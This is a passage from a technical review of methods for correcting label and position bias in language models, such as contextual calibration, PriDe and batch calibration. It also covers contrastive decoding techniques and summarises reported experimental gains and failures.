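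The averages are also specific to the dataset, model and prompt format with which the user measured them. When Bhatt and Ivanova reused averages on another dataset, the averages kept most of their benefit only 22% of the time. With another model or prompt format, this fell to 10%.

### Reordering the options

For questions with lettered options, a user can cancel a model's bias toward certain positions by moving the answers around. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found that moving every right answer to position A raised Llama-30B's accuracy on a general-knowledge exam from 53.1% to 68.2%, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%.

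The letters mattered more than the positions. The share of questions GPT-3.5 answered correctly varied with the letter of the right answer, with a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points. Shuffling the letters, so that the first option might carry the letter C, barely changed this (5.1), but removing them lowered it to 1.0. Removing the letters would follow Eurachem's advice to eliminate a bias before correcting it, but Zheng and colleagues found that it usually reduced accuracy, because most models then had to score the full text of each answer.

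Their correction, PriDe, works as follows:

1. Take a small share of the questions, such as 5%. Nobody needs to know the right answers.
2. Run each one several times, rotating the answers so that each appears once beside each letter.
3. For each letter, average its log-probability over the rotations, and convert the averages back to probabilities. These are the letter preferences for that question.
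4. Average the letter preferences over the sampled questions.
5. Run every other question once, and divide each letter's probability by its average preference.

Suppose a question has two options, A and B. The content of the right answer adds 1.0 to its log-odds, and the letter A adds 0.4 to the log-odds of whichever answer it labels. The log-odds for A are 1.4 when A labels the right answer and −0.6 when the answers are swapped. Their average is 0.4, which is the preference for the letter A. The content signal cancels because it is added in one ordering and subtracted in the other, so PriDe does not rely on the assumption that some input is free of signal.

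PriDe assumes that the preferences for content and letter add up, and that the order of the options does not change how the model judges their content. This is only roughly true, since Zhang and colleagues found that reversing a list could still change answers after they had averaged over rotations. PriDe mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence, and the new answer was typically one of the model's top two.

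PriDe needs 150 extra runs for 1,000 four-option questions with a 5% sample, whereas rotating the options in every question would need 3,000. The letter preferences transferred reasonably well between subjects, though accuracy could drop slightly when the subjects were very different. GPT-3.5's probabilities were not available, so Zheng and colleagues estimated them by sampling 100 answers to each prompt, which takes far more computation. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO (2026)* still includes PriDe in its experiments.

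### Labels of several tokens

Contextual calibration in its original form uses only the first token of each label, so it cannot distinguish "very positive" from "very negative". Using the whole label favours short labels, because a label's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and each extra token makes that product smaller.

*Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* proposes normalised contextual calibration. The method scores a label of n tokens by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, which is the nth root of their product. It computes the same score for the label with five null inputs, averages the results, and divides the original score by that average.

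Suppose the model gives the label "Health" a probability of 10%, and gives the three tokens of "Business & Finance" 5%, 90% and 90%. The product for the long label is 4.05%, so "Health" ranks first. Taking the cube root of that product raises the long label's score to 0.343, well above the 0.10 for "Health", but only because its last two tokens are easy to guess from the first. Now suppose a null input gives "Health" 8% and the tokens of the long label 4%, 90% and 90%, whose product has a cube root of 0.319. Dividing each label's original score by its null score gives 1.25 for "Health" and 1.08 for "Business & Finance", so "Health" ranks first again.

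In the example, the real text made both labels 25% more likely than the null input did, yet they did not tie. Taking the cube root shrinks the evidence for a three-token label to a third of its size on the log scale. The method therefore gives less weight to evidence about longer labels, whether it supports or contradicts them.

Leaving out the root made the results much worse. Averaged over eight datasets, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters had an F1 score of 54.2 with no correction, 15.4 after dividing whole-label probabilities without the root, and 63.5 with the full method. The paper attributes the drop to overcompensation, in which the division penalises short labels and pushes predictions toward long ones. The full method scored lower than raw probabilities on news topics (78.0 against 83.8) and five-level film ratings (38.2 against 42.3), where the labels are few and simple and the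 prompt's examples already covered them all.

The method needs the probability of every token in every label. OpenAI's interface has typically returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, which isn't enough for a task with 77 labels.

### Prompts that change with each query

If the labelled examples change with every query, doing three null runs per query would quadruple the number of model runs. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* instead estimates the change in bias from probabilities the model computes while reading the examples. A language model processes its prompt from left to right, so just before each example's label it has computed a probability for every possible label. The surprise of an example is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the label that follows. The surprise is 2.3 if that probability was 10% and 0.1 if it was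 90%.

The idea is that a surprising label shifts the model's lean toward that label more than an expected one does. The paper checked this on four two-label datasets by inserting extra examples into a fixed prompt, and larger surprises did go with larger shifts. The method then has three steps:

1. For each example in the prompt, record the log-probability of every label, with a sign that marks whether it was the right one.
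2. Feed these numbers in order to a small neural network, which outputs one adjustment per label.
3. Add the adjustments to the label log-probabilities for the query.

The small network has to learn from queries with known answers. It raised the average accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model over eight datasets from 74.1% to 78.7%, using prompts with three examples chosen because they shared words with the query. Rerunning null inputs for every query lowered average accuracy to 72.8%.

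When the network is trained on answers, it learns whatever adjustment makes those answers most likely, which need not equal the offset. If 90% of the right answers to the training queries were "no", it would learn to keep a bias toward "no". That bias would be harmful unless later queries had the same mix of answers, in which case it would be useful.

### What each method needs

The other methods correct toward equal base rates. A user who knows the true base rates can add them back on the log scale, but this does not fully correct batch calibration. In the help-desk example, every score would still be 1.6 too high, because the batch average also included evidence from the inputs.

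| Method | Access needed | Extra model calls | Assumption about base rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | Label probabilities | 3 per prompt | All labels are equally common |
| Mutual-information scoring | Probabilities of full answers | 1 short run per answer option | Each listed answer is equally likely before the question |
| Batch calibration | Label probabilities and a batch of unlabelled inputs | None | All labels are equally common, in the batch and in use |
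| RBCorr | Label probabilities and about 100 labelled questions | None if the questions are part of the data, otherwise about 100 | All labels are equally common in use |
| PriDe | Letter probabilities, or many sampled answers | 3 per sampled question with four options | The right answer is equally likely to be beside any letter |
| Normalised contextual calibration | Probabilities of every token in every label | 5 null inputs per prompt, scored for every label | All labels are equally common |
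| Surprise Calibration | Label probabilities throughout the prompt, and labelled queries for training | 1 per training query | Training queries have the same mix of labels as later ones |

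## Where the correction has helped and where it has failed

Zhao and colleagues reported large gains from contextual calibration on GPT-3, a 2020 model. Four studies from 2026 tested the method on newer models, where it raised accuracy by more than 11 points on some tasks and lowered it by up to 14 points on others. In many cases it left lopsided answers just as lopsided.

### It helps when answers are badly lopsided

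Bhatt and Ivanova compared contextual calibration with batch calibration and their own method, RBCorr, on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt contained an instruction and two worked examples. In all ten test sets, each option was correct equally often.

They tracked accuracy alongside a measure of lopsidedness:

lopsidedness = ½ Σ | option's share of the right answers − option's share of the model's answers |

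The sum runs over the options, and the result is the smallest share of answers that would have to change for the two mixes to match. A model that answers "Yes" to every question in a balanced yes-or-no test has a lopsidedness of 50%.

The table shows the base model's accuracy, the change in points under each method, and its lopsidedness before and after contextual calibration.

| Test | Accuracy before | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration | RBCorr | Lopsidedness |
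|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, yes or no | 74.2 | +11.8 | +12.1 | +12.4 | 20.3% → 2.1% |
| Reading comprehension, yes or no | 59.0 | +11.8 | +26.5 | +28.9 | 41.0% → 28.7% |
| Properties of things, yes or no | 79.0 | +6.9 | +8.5 | +8.0 | 18.5% → 8.7% |
| Everyday knowledge, yes or no | 65.9 | +6.6 | +6.0 | +6.6 | 30.5% → 2.5% |
| Entailment, 3 options (SNLI) | 49.0 | +11.7 | +4.3 | +5.4 | 33.3% → 30.4% |
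| Entailment, 3 options (MultiNLI) | 49.2 | +8.7 | +8.8 | +9.9 | 33.1% → 33.2% |
| MMLU humanities, 4 options | 52.5 | −10.0 | −0.4 | −0.7 | 12.5% → 53.4% |
| MMLU social science, 4 options | 69.7 | −14.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 | 3.8% → 38.6% |
| MMLU science and mathematics, 4 options | 52.1 | −10.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 | 14.6% → 51.6% |
| MMLU other subjects, 4 options | 68.3 | −9.5 | −0.7 | −0.3 | 8.1% → 34.0% |

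All the losses above one point came from contextual calibration on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The paper does not explain why. On the social science questions, the model's answers were almost perfectly balanced before the correction, so there was little offset to remove, and the imbalance afterwards must have come from the null reading. Perhaps "N/A" replaced the four options as well as the question. The model would then have had only the two worked examples to go on, and it may have favored their answers, C and B.

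The gains and losses were both smaller with the instruction-tuned model. The largest gain from contextual calibration was 4.4 points, and the losses on MMLU ranged from 0.3 to 1.7 points.

Across 20 comparisons, contextual calibration raised accuracy in all eight that started with lopsidedness above 18% and lowered it in all seven that started below 9%. Results were split in the other five. This fits the rule that subtraction helps only when m² + v < b², since a small offset b leaves little to correct while the null reading's own error stays the same. But six of the seven nearly balanced cases used MMLU questions, so their format could be the real cause.

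Accuracy and the balance of answers did not always improve together. On SNLI, contextual calibration raised accuracy the most of the three methods but barely made the answers more balanced. It seems to have replaced one uneven mix of answers with another that happened to be right more often. Batch calibration and RBCorr balanced the answers better but raised accuracy less than half as much.

### Corrections rarely transfer

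Bhatt and Ivanova tested whether RBCorr's corrections could be reused with a different dataset, model or prompt format, changing one at a time. They kept transfers within the same model family and question type, which should have made success easier. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the reduction in lopsidedness that a fresh correction achieved.

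| What changed | Successful transfers | Average change in accuracy | Average change in lopsidedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 200 of 912 (22%) | +1.3 points | −2.5 points |
| Model | 105 of 1,008 (10%) | −0.1 points | +3.0 points |
| Prompt format | 65 of 624 (10%) | 0.0 points | +1.4 points |

On average, a correction borrowed from another model or prompt format did not improve accuracy and made the answers slightly more lopsided. Transfer could also work in one direction but not the other.

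These corrections were averages over real questions rather than null readings, but both estimate the same offset. If the offset changes this much between prompt formats, a saved null reading will also become inaccurate when the format changes. Contextual calibration takes only three extra runs per prompt, so there is little reason to reuse an old reading.

### How much of the lean a null input reproduces

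Guo and Yuan studied cases where the correction fails. They gave five models prompts with eight labelled examples, tried 20 pairs of label words, and tested 200 queries split evenly between the labels. In 45 of the 86 combinations of model and label pair they could score, the model gave at least 80% of the queries the same label and its accuracy was close to chance.

Batch calibration restored balance in all 45 unbalanced combinations, contextual calibration in only 16, and a per-query version of mutual-information scoring in 4. Contextual calibration also unbalanced 2 of the 41 combinations that were already balanced, and the mutual-information method unbalanced 5. In nine of the 45, accuracy did not recover even after batch calibration, because the centred scores no longer distinguished one query from another.

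Three of the five models are diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill it in over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Contextual calibration restored balance in 6 of the 26 cases from these models and in 10 of the 19 cases from the two ordinary models. The overall figure of 16 out of 45 therefore somewhat understates how often the correction works on the models most people use.

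The failures depend on how much of the lean the null input reproduced, a fraction that Guo and Yuan call the prior share. In the 38 most severe cases, where at least 95% of the answers were the same, low shares were never enough:

| Prior share | Severe cases | Balance restored |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.55 | 18 | 0 |
| 0.55 up to 0.8 | 15 | 5 |
| 0.8 or more | 5 | 4 |

The correction's effect on the choice between "circle" and "square" differed between models. With Llama-3, the response to the null input captured 95% of the bias toward "circle", and subtracting it reduced the share of "circle" answers from 100% to 49%. With the diffusion model LLaDA, the response to the null input captured 69% of the bias, and every answer was still "circle" after the correction.

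The outcome depends on how large the remaining lean is compared with the signal from the query, not on the prior share alone. If the lean is 10, a prior share of 0.8 leaves 2, which may outweigh that signal. If the lean is 3, the same share leaves 0.6. A large remaining lean may be why Qwen3.5 still answered "circle" every time, although its null reading captured 80% of the lean.

Null readings did even worse when there were more labels. In a follow-up experiment, the models sorted news articles into four topics, using 12 sets of label words. Contextual calibration restored balance in 49 of 894 collapsed cases (5.5%), while batch calibration did so in 824. With four labels, several offsets from the null reading have to be right at once.

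### A lean that appears only with real inputs

The low prior shares suggest that part of the lean is absent when the model sees a null input. The offset can be split into two parts:

b = a + c

Here a is the bias that the prompt produces whatever the input, and c is the extra bias that appears only when a real text follows the examples. If the null input is neutral, its reading is a, so subtracting it removes a and leaves c. The prior share is then a / (a + c). A nonzero c violates the condition that null and real inputs share the same offset.

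The word pair "positive" and "negative" fits this account well. When LLaDA used it to label film reviews, contextual calibration reduced the share of "positive" answers to between 56% and 61% for prompts with up to 16 examples. With 24 examples, the share returned to 100%, although the null reading came from the same longer prompt. Guo and Yuan conclude that the bias created by the examples had grown larger than the amount the subtraction removed. Kumar and colleagues found similar interactions in their pronoun task, where simple repetition of an earlier pronoun could not explain the effect of context.

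Another explanation is that the null input carries signal of its own. "N/A" might count as a negative review, for instance, which would shrink a null reading that should lean toward "positive". Three results count against this as the main cause in Guo and Yuan's experiment:

- Random words from the task's own texts also repaired 16 cases, and all but one were the same cases. If the string "N/A" were the problem, very different words should have helped in different cases.
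- In all 38 severe cases, the null reading leaned in the same direction as the real queries. It was wrong about the size of the lean, but never about which label the model favoured.
- The null reading never exceeded the real lean, and the highest prior share was 0.95. Stray signal should sometimes have pushed it too high.

The third point is weaker than it looks because Guo and Yuan chose these cases for their extreme lean with real queries, which makes ratios below 1 more likely whatever the cause. The three points also don't rule out an error common to all null inputs, which could arise because none of those inputs is a real text. Such an error is hard to distinguish from c.

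Label length does not explain the collapse either. Guo and Yuan tried normalised contextual calibration, which adjusts for labels of several tokens, on 15 collapsed cases, and it restored balance in none of them. They also made up three new word pairs with equal token counts, and models still collapsed on them.

A non-neutral null input better explains the correction's failures on tasks that compare two texts, because putting "N/A" in both slots makes the texts match. In *Batch Calibration*, contextual calibration lowered the accuracy of a small version of Google's PaLM 2 from 81.2% to 56.9% on QNLI, a task where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question.

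The effect of the correction depended on the model. With the large version of PaLM 2, it raised accuracy on QNLI from 64.7% to 69.7%. On MultiNLI, it lowered the small version's accuracy from 68.5% to 60.1% and raised the large version's from 72.8% to 79.5%. Averaged over 13 tasks, the small version lost 3.8 points and the large one gained 2.7. A user can't tell from the wording of a null input whether it will work, so they have to test it on the model they plan to use.

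### Ratings that change when the scale is reversed

Some unstable answers do not come from a constant bias, or at least not from one that a null input can measure. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* asked models to rate texts on a numbered scale. In one version of the prompt, 1 was the most negative rating, and in the other it was the most positive. A consistent model would rate each text as equally positive or negative in both versions.

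Ten models from seven companies all failed this test to some degree when rating films on a five-level scale. Reversing the scale changed 8.5% of GPT-5.4's ratings and 19.5% of Llama 4 Maverick's, even with random sampling turned off.

The study then tried corrections on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, using five datasets. Reversal changed about 13% of its ratings before any correction.

| Correction | Change in ratings affected by reversal | Change in accuracy |
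|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | +3.3 points (standard deviation 4.6) | −2.9 points (4.7) |
| PriDe | +0.7 points (1.5) | +0.9 points (1.3) |

All four averages are smaller than their standard deviations, so the experiment does not show that either method reliably does harm. But neither method made the ratings more stable, as a correction for label bias should. If a model tends to choose 4 regardless of what the number means, reversing the scale turns a bias toward "positive" into a bias toward "negative". Removing that bias should bring the ratings on the two scales closer together.

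The study's design may have put both methods at a disadvantage. For contextual calibration, the study used "N/A" as the only null input and took a separate reading for each version of the scale. The two readings can have different errors, which can push the two ratings apart. PriDe normally moves each answer through every position so that the effect of the content cancels out, but this study only reversed the scale. On a five-point scale, 3 means "neutral" in both directions, so reversal can't separate a bias toward the number 3 from real evidence that a text is neutral. The study also estimated PriDe's correction from only ten texts.

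Changing the task worked better. On the three datasets with more than two labels, the model was given a set of reference texts, one for each rating, and chose the one closest in sentiment to the new text. The share of ratings affected by reversal fell by 18.1 points, while accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. Part of the improvement probably came from taking a majority vote over five sets of reference texts.

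### Using the correction as a diagnostic

Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026), in *TriCalRAG*, used contextual calibration to find out why a model's answers were lopsided. They asked two open models whether short extracts from computer logs showed a fault. Half of the extracts did. Without examples, Mistral-Small reported a fault in 99% to 100% of the extracts on three of the four datasets, and its accuracy there was between 50.0% and 50.7%. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, looked better at 0.67 to 0.72, but a program that always reports a fault would score 0.67.

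The models did much better when the prompt included three similar past incidents with their correct labels. Patel and colleagues wanted to know whether these retrieved examples helped only by removing a fixed label bias. If so, subtracting the bias should have the same effect. They scored 24 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, and counted a combination as lopsided if the model reported faults in more than 85% or fewer than 15% of extracts.

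| Prompt | No correction | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Two fixed examples | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Three retrieved examples | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Total | 11 of 24 | 10 of 24 | 12 of 24 |

Neither correction came close to matching retrieval, and contextual calibration made two previously balanced combinations lopsided. Patel and colleagues conclude that retrieval does more than correct a fixed bias. That seems right, because retrieved examples give the model new information about the log extract, while a fixed subtraction only moves a threshold.

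There may still have been a fixed bias, though. Batch calibration balances the answers only if about half of the scores lie above their average. Suppose 130 of 150 extracts have log-odds of 3 and the other 20 have log-odds of −7. The average is 1.67, and after subtracting it the model still reports a fault in 130 extracts, or 87%. Subtracting the median would also fail here, because so many scores are tied. A better test would be whether any threshold gives good accuracy, since the count of lopsided combinations does not measure accuracy.

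### What balanced test sets cannot show

The test sets of Bhatt and Ivanova, Guo and Yuan, and Patel and colleagues all contain equal numbers of each label. This is a sensible way to test what a model can do, because a model cannot score well by always giving the most common answer. But it also means that when a correction pushes a model's answers toward equal shares, those are the true shares in every test.

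Suppose a stream of messages is 90% ordinary and 10% urgent, and a model labels them in exactly those proportions. Measured against the true mix, its lopsidedness is zero, and a correction that makes the labels half and half raises that lopsidedness to 40%. Measured against equal shares, the same correction seems to be an improvement, from 40% to zero. The two measurements are identical on a balanced test set, so results on such a set can't be used to tell whether the correction removed a bias or a true base rate.

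Batch calibration succeeded in all 45 of Guo and Yuan's cases, but the same caution applies because the method had the advantage of averaging over a batch with exactly the same number of examples for each label.

### Results on unequal labels

There is less evidence from data with unequal labels, and most of it concerns corrections based on averages over real inputs, not on the response to a null input. Two of the tasks in *Batch Calibration* ask whether two sentences or questions mean the same thing, which is true of about two thirds of the pairs in MRPC and a little over a third in QQP. With the large version of PaLM 2, batch calibration lowered accuracy from 73.2% to 70.4% on MRPC and from 82.6% to 79.6% on QQP. With the small version, it raised accuracy to 70.1% on MRPC and 71.5% on QQP. Before correction, the small model was 7 to 19 points less accurate than the large one, so it may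 have had a larger bias, which would make the correction worthwhile despite the loss of the base rate.

In the same paper, choosing the correction strength with labelled examples gave the largest gains over full strength on CB (8.9 points), MRPC (5.7) and QQP (2.0), while the other ten tasks changed by between −1.8 and +1.0 points. Some labels are more common than others in CB, MRPC and QQP, so the gains would fit with full subtraction having removed part of a real base rate. The evidence is only suggestive, because CB is a very small dataset and BoolQ, where about 62% of the answers are "yes", gained only 0.9 points.

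Zhang and colleagues ran a much larger test on 46,320 decisions from a public collection. Removing three quarters of the average lean lowered accuracy from 68.0% to 65.0% for one Qwen model and from 67.6% to 65.6% for another. The same step had raised average accuracy by 0.7 to 2.9 points on their three smaller tasks. They do not say whether an uneven mix of labels caused the loss.

A user can estimate the true shares from unlabelled data instead of assuming they are equal. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) simulated this using the method of repeated guesses that Saerens and colleagues described, and measured the distance between the estimated mix and the true one on the same scale as lopsidedness. With 150 classes, the distance was 36% if the user kept the old mix. Estimating the new one cut it to between 7% and 11%, depending on how reliably an earlier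 step had narrowed down the possible classes. The distance was still only about 8% when the simulation added a label bias to the model's probabilities. These figures don't measure the accuracy of individual answers.

Any such estimate has to separate a true imbalance between classes from the model's bias. *Learning What the True Labels Would Teach* (2026) notes that, in a model that classifies images by comparing them with class names, both add one offset per class to the logits, so the text side of the model can't be used to tell them apart. The method therefore starts with equal class shares and uses the images to revise them. If the original imbalance returns, that is evidence from the images for keeping it.

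## Subtracting a null response during text generation and retrieval

To correct text as a model writes it, researchers run the model twice at every step, once with the input that matters and once without it, and combine the two sets of logits. For each possible next token, the usual formula is

score = (1 + a) × logit with the input − a × logit without it

The strength a is a positive number, often 0.5 or 1. The model chooses a token using these scores, appends it to both versions of the prompt, and repeats.

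### Amplifying what the input changed

Rearranging the formula shows how it differs from removing an offset:

score = logit with the input + a × (logit with the input − logit without it)

The formula keeps the token's original logit and adds a bonus or penalty proportional to the change the input made. If p is the logit without the input and e is that change, the original logit is p + e. Plain subtraction would leave only e, while this formula gives p + (1 + a)e, which keeps the null response p and gives extra weight to the input's effect.

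Dividing every score by 1 + a doesn't change which token ranks first, so the top token is the same as under a partial subtraction with λ = a / (1 + a). This subtracts a third of the null reading at a = 0.5 and half at a = 1. The extra factor of 1 + a concentrates probability on the highest-scoring tokens, which matters only if the model samples tokens at random instead of always taking the top one.

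Suppose only two tokens are in contention:

| Token | Logit with the input | Logit without it | Change | Score at a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.8 | +0.2 | 2.2 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.2 | +1.3 | 2.8 |

With the input alone, the model gives A a probability of 62%. After the correction, B has a probability of 65%. B is more likely than A at any correction strength above about 0.45.

This can correct a stereotype. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a picture of a black banana. Adding more noise to the picture made the model give "black" a lower probability and favour "yellow" and "green", the colours that text usually associates with bananas. If A is "yellow" and B is "black", the picture moved the model toward the right answer but not far enough, and the formula increases that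 shift so that the model chooses "black".

The same arithmetic can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, asked a model who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. It correctly answered Michael Gambon, both from memory and with a passage that named him. Amplifying the passage's effect changed the answer to Richard Harris, the first actor. The passage mentioned Harris's death, which may have raised his score more than Gambon's, since Gambon's was already high.

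Bayes' rule counts the evidence once, so the formula helps only if the model gives the input too little weight. Setting a = 1 restores the full strength of evidence that the model uses at half its proper strength, but it double-counts evidence that the model already weighs correctly. A user can't determine which case applies from the two sets of logits.

### Why the formula needs a cutoff

If the example had a third token, C, with a logit of −3.0 with the input and −9.5 without it, the model would give C a probability of only 0.4% with the input. But because the input raises C's logit by 6.5, C's score at a = 1 would be 3.5, higher than the scores of both A and B. Zhao and colleagues' division had the same weakness when the "labels" were a whole vocabulary.

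To prevent this, Leng and colleagues use a plausibility cutoff. A token remains a candidate only if its probability with the input is at least β times the top token's probability. With β = 0.1, the threshold in the example is 6.2%, which keeps B and removes C. They point out that a model's predictions from a distorted image still reflect grammar and common sense, so penalising all of them would suppress valid words and promote implausible ones.

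The cutoff also changes the output by itself. When a model samples, removing unlikely tokens makes the text more like the result of greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token. Comparing corrected sampling with ordinary sampling therefore measures the combined effect of the subtraction and the cutoff.

### Removing the document

Context-aware decoding applies the formula to questions about a document. The null input is the same prompt with the document removed, so the second run shows how the model would answer from memory. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a document listing Argentina's football World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022. When asked how many the country had won, Meta's LLaMA still answered "Two", partly because its training data was out of date. The paper's formula has no plausibility cutoff.

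In their hardest test, they gave the model questions with supporting documents in which they had replaced the right answer with a random name, and the model had to answer with that name. At a = 1, LLaMA-30B's accuracy rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. With the original documents, it rose from 23.8% to 34.0%. When the model summarized news articles with a = 0.5, its score for factual consistency with the article rose from 76.8 to 87.8.

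In the test with replaced names, the document's answer always counts as correct, so a model scores better by ignoring what it learned in training. The original documents are a fairer test, and on them the method slightly lowered the scores of models that already did well. Google's FLAN-T5 fell from 85.5% to 82.5% in its 11-billion-parameter version and from 81.8% to 80.3% in its smaller one. Shi and colleagues note that FLAN-T5 had been trained on this dataset. That fits the double-counting explanation, since a model trained to answer from these documents probably gives them enough weight already.

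Later work found larger losses. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) reports that context-aware decoding did 13.6% worse on average than greedy decoding when the document and the model's memory did not conflict. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) explains why no fixed value of a works in every case. If the document is wrong and the memory right, a positive value of a amplifies the error without limit. Values between −1 and 0 blend the two sets of logits instead, but they undercorrect when the document is right. The paper's method switches between the two approaches at each token. When the model should have ignored a wrong document, this raised accuracy from below 6% to only 16–33%.

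*CoCoA* (2025) also attributes the problem to the fixed strength, so it adjusts the strength at each token according to the model's confidence. But it also wrongly changed the Dumbledore answer to Richard Harris.

Tao and Agrawal go further and often skip the contrast altogether. Their method works as follows:

1. If the two runs nearly agree and the run without the document is confident, use that run's logits unchanged.
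2. Otherwise, if the run with the document is confident, use its logits unchanged.
3. Use a contrastive formula only when neither condition holds.

They tested it on two sizes of Llama 3.1 and on Ministral 3, and concluded that contrast was rarely necessary. Part of their test favours that conclusion, because its "helpful" passages are all ones the model had already used correctly without correction, so amplification could only do harm there. For example, when asked who voiced the T. rex in *The Good Dinosaur*, a model that had read a passage naming Sam Elliott answered correctly, but all three contrastive methods changed the answer to Woody Harrelson.

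Tao and Agrawal could not run any of these methods on GPT-5.2 or GPT-5 mini because OpenAI's interface does not expose the logits the methods need. They did find that adding a passage with no useful information sometimes caused these models to get questions wrong that they had answered correctly from memory.

An empty space is also a poor match for a document, because the difference between the two runs then includes the effect of having any passage at all, and the formula amplifies that too. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that Cheng and colleagues (2024) put passages in front of questions that models could answer from memory. The models abandoned their answers in over 60% of cases, even when the passage was irrelevant. In the paper's example, a passage about medieval poetry precedes a question about who directed *The Dark Knight*. An irrelevant passage of similar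 length would be a closer match, like a chemist's procedural blank.

### Removing the prompt

Classifier-free guidance came from image generators, where it makes pictures follow their descriptions more closely. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023) adapted it to text in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*. The null input is the text without the prompt. In their standard tests, they kept only the prompt's last token, so the run on the null input measured which words usually follow that token. They write the strength as γ = 1 + a and mostly used γ = 1.5. Like Shi and colleagues' formula, theirs has no cutoff.

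The table shows accuracy before and after the correction on three tests. The model predicts the last word of a passage in LAMBADA, answers trivia questions in TriviaQA, and answers yes-or-no questions about a text in BoolQ.

| Model | LAMBADA | TriviaQA | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 51.2 → 62.5 | 14.7 → 15.2 | 61.8 → 62.6 |
| Pythia-12B | 70.4 → 80.6 | 33.4 → 32.1 | 67.6 → 67.8 |
| LLaMA-7B | 73.6 → 81.3 | 56.0 → 52.7 | 73.1 → 71.8 |
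| LLaMA-65B | 79.1 → 84.0 | 73.3 → 71.8 | 84.8 → 83.0 |

All 15 models improved on LAMBADA. The method suits this task because the last word of each passage depends on the whole passage, and the correction penalises words that merely tend to follow the preceding word. On TriviaQA, the models that lost accuracy were exactly those that started above 20%. On BoolQ, only the four LLaMA models lost accuracy. Perhaps the stronger models already gave the question enough weight, although that would not explain why they still improved on LAMBADA.

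On HellaSwag, Holtzman and colleagues found that mutual-information scoring, which subtracts all of a continuation's own log-probability, lowered GPT-3's accuracy. Guidance at γ = 1.5 subtracts only about a third as much, relative to the rest of the score, and it raised LLaMA-65B's accuracy from 84.1% to 86.3%. The models and reference prompts differ, so this comparison is only weak evidence that the null response contains some information worth keeping.

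The strength of the guidance also matters for longer answers. Sanchez and colleagues had two models reason step by step through school mathematics problems. Mild guidance produced more answers in a valid format and more correct ones. Strong guidance reduced accuracy, although the format stayed valid.

A user can replace the empty null in the second run with an unwanted prompt, and the formula then pushes the text away from that prompt. The second run roughly doubles the computation whatever the null is.

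### Adding noise to the image

Visual contrastive decoding tries to stop object hallucination, in which a model describes objects that aren't in a picture. The null input is the same picture with random noise added and the question unchanged. Leng and colleagues reasoned that a model given an unclear picture will rely more on patterns from its training, such as forks appearing near dining tables, and that subtracting its response should remove their effect. They used a = 1 and a cutoff of β = 0.1.

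Their main test was POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", half of which have the answer "Yes". On photographs from the COCO collection, with absent objects chosen at random, the accuracy of the open model LLaVA-1.5 rose from 83.3% to 87.7%. The gain came from identifying more of the objects that were present (83.3%, up from 72.8%), not from reporting fewer absent ones. The share of its "Yes" answers that were right fell slightly, from 92.1% to 91.4%.

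Yin, Si and Wang (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* that the improvement has nothing to do with hallucination. They repeated the test with greedy decoding, which removes the effect of the cutoff, and recorded how often the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes". In the second set of questions below, the absent objects are ones that often appear with the objects in the picture.

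| | COCO, random absent objects | GQA, likely absent objects |
|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 87.1% correct, 39.2% "Yes" | 80.9% correct, 54.0% "Yes" |
| Noisy picture alone | 76.7% correct, 28.2% "Yes" | 71.5% correct, 41.3% "Yes" |
| After the correction | 88.6% correct, 46.4% "Yes" | 78.0% correct, 63.3% "Yes" |

The noisy picture made the model answer "No" more often, so subtracting the model's response to that picture pushed its answers toward "Yes". This helped on the first set, where the model had answered "Yes" too rarely, but hurt on the second, where it already answered "Yes" too often.

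Yin and colleagues explain the lean toward "Yes" with a picture of fruit, in which LLaVA wrongly counted four uncut fruits. As the noise increased, it counted three, two and then none, and after the correction it still counted four. Noise hides objects instead of making the model imagine them, so "No" is a sensible answer when an object has vanished. The null reading is therefore a justified response to a missing object, but the formula subtracts it as if it were a bias.

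They then tried to reproduce the gains with methods that have no connection to hallucination:

- **Asking for "Yes".** They added an instruction to answer "Yes" if possible. Accuracy on the COCO questions rose from 87.1% to 87.6%.
- **Breaking ties toward "Yes".** Whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" were close, they set the answer to "Yes". Accuracy rose to 89.6%, above the 88.6% from visual contrastive decoding.
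- **The cutoff alone.** They sampled answers with the plausibility cutoff but no subtraction. On the GQA questions, accuracy rose by 1.2 to 1.6 points, compared with 1.3 to 2.8 for the full method.

One of their examples shows how the cutoff can do this. Asked about a cell phone that wasn't in the picture, the model gave "No" a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%. Sampling from these probabilities would produce the wrong answer 8.8% of the time. The cutoff removes any answer below 9.1%, so the output is always "No".

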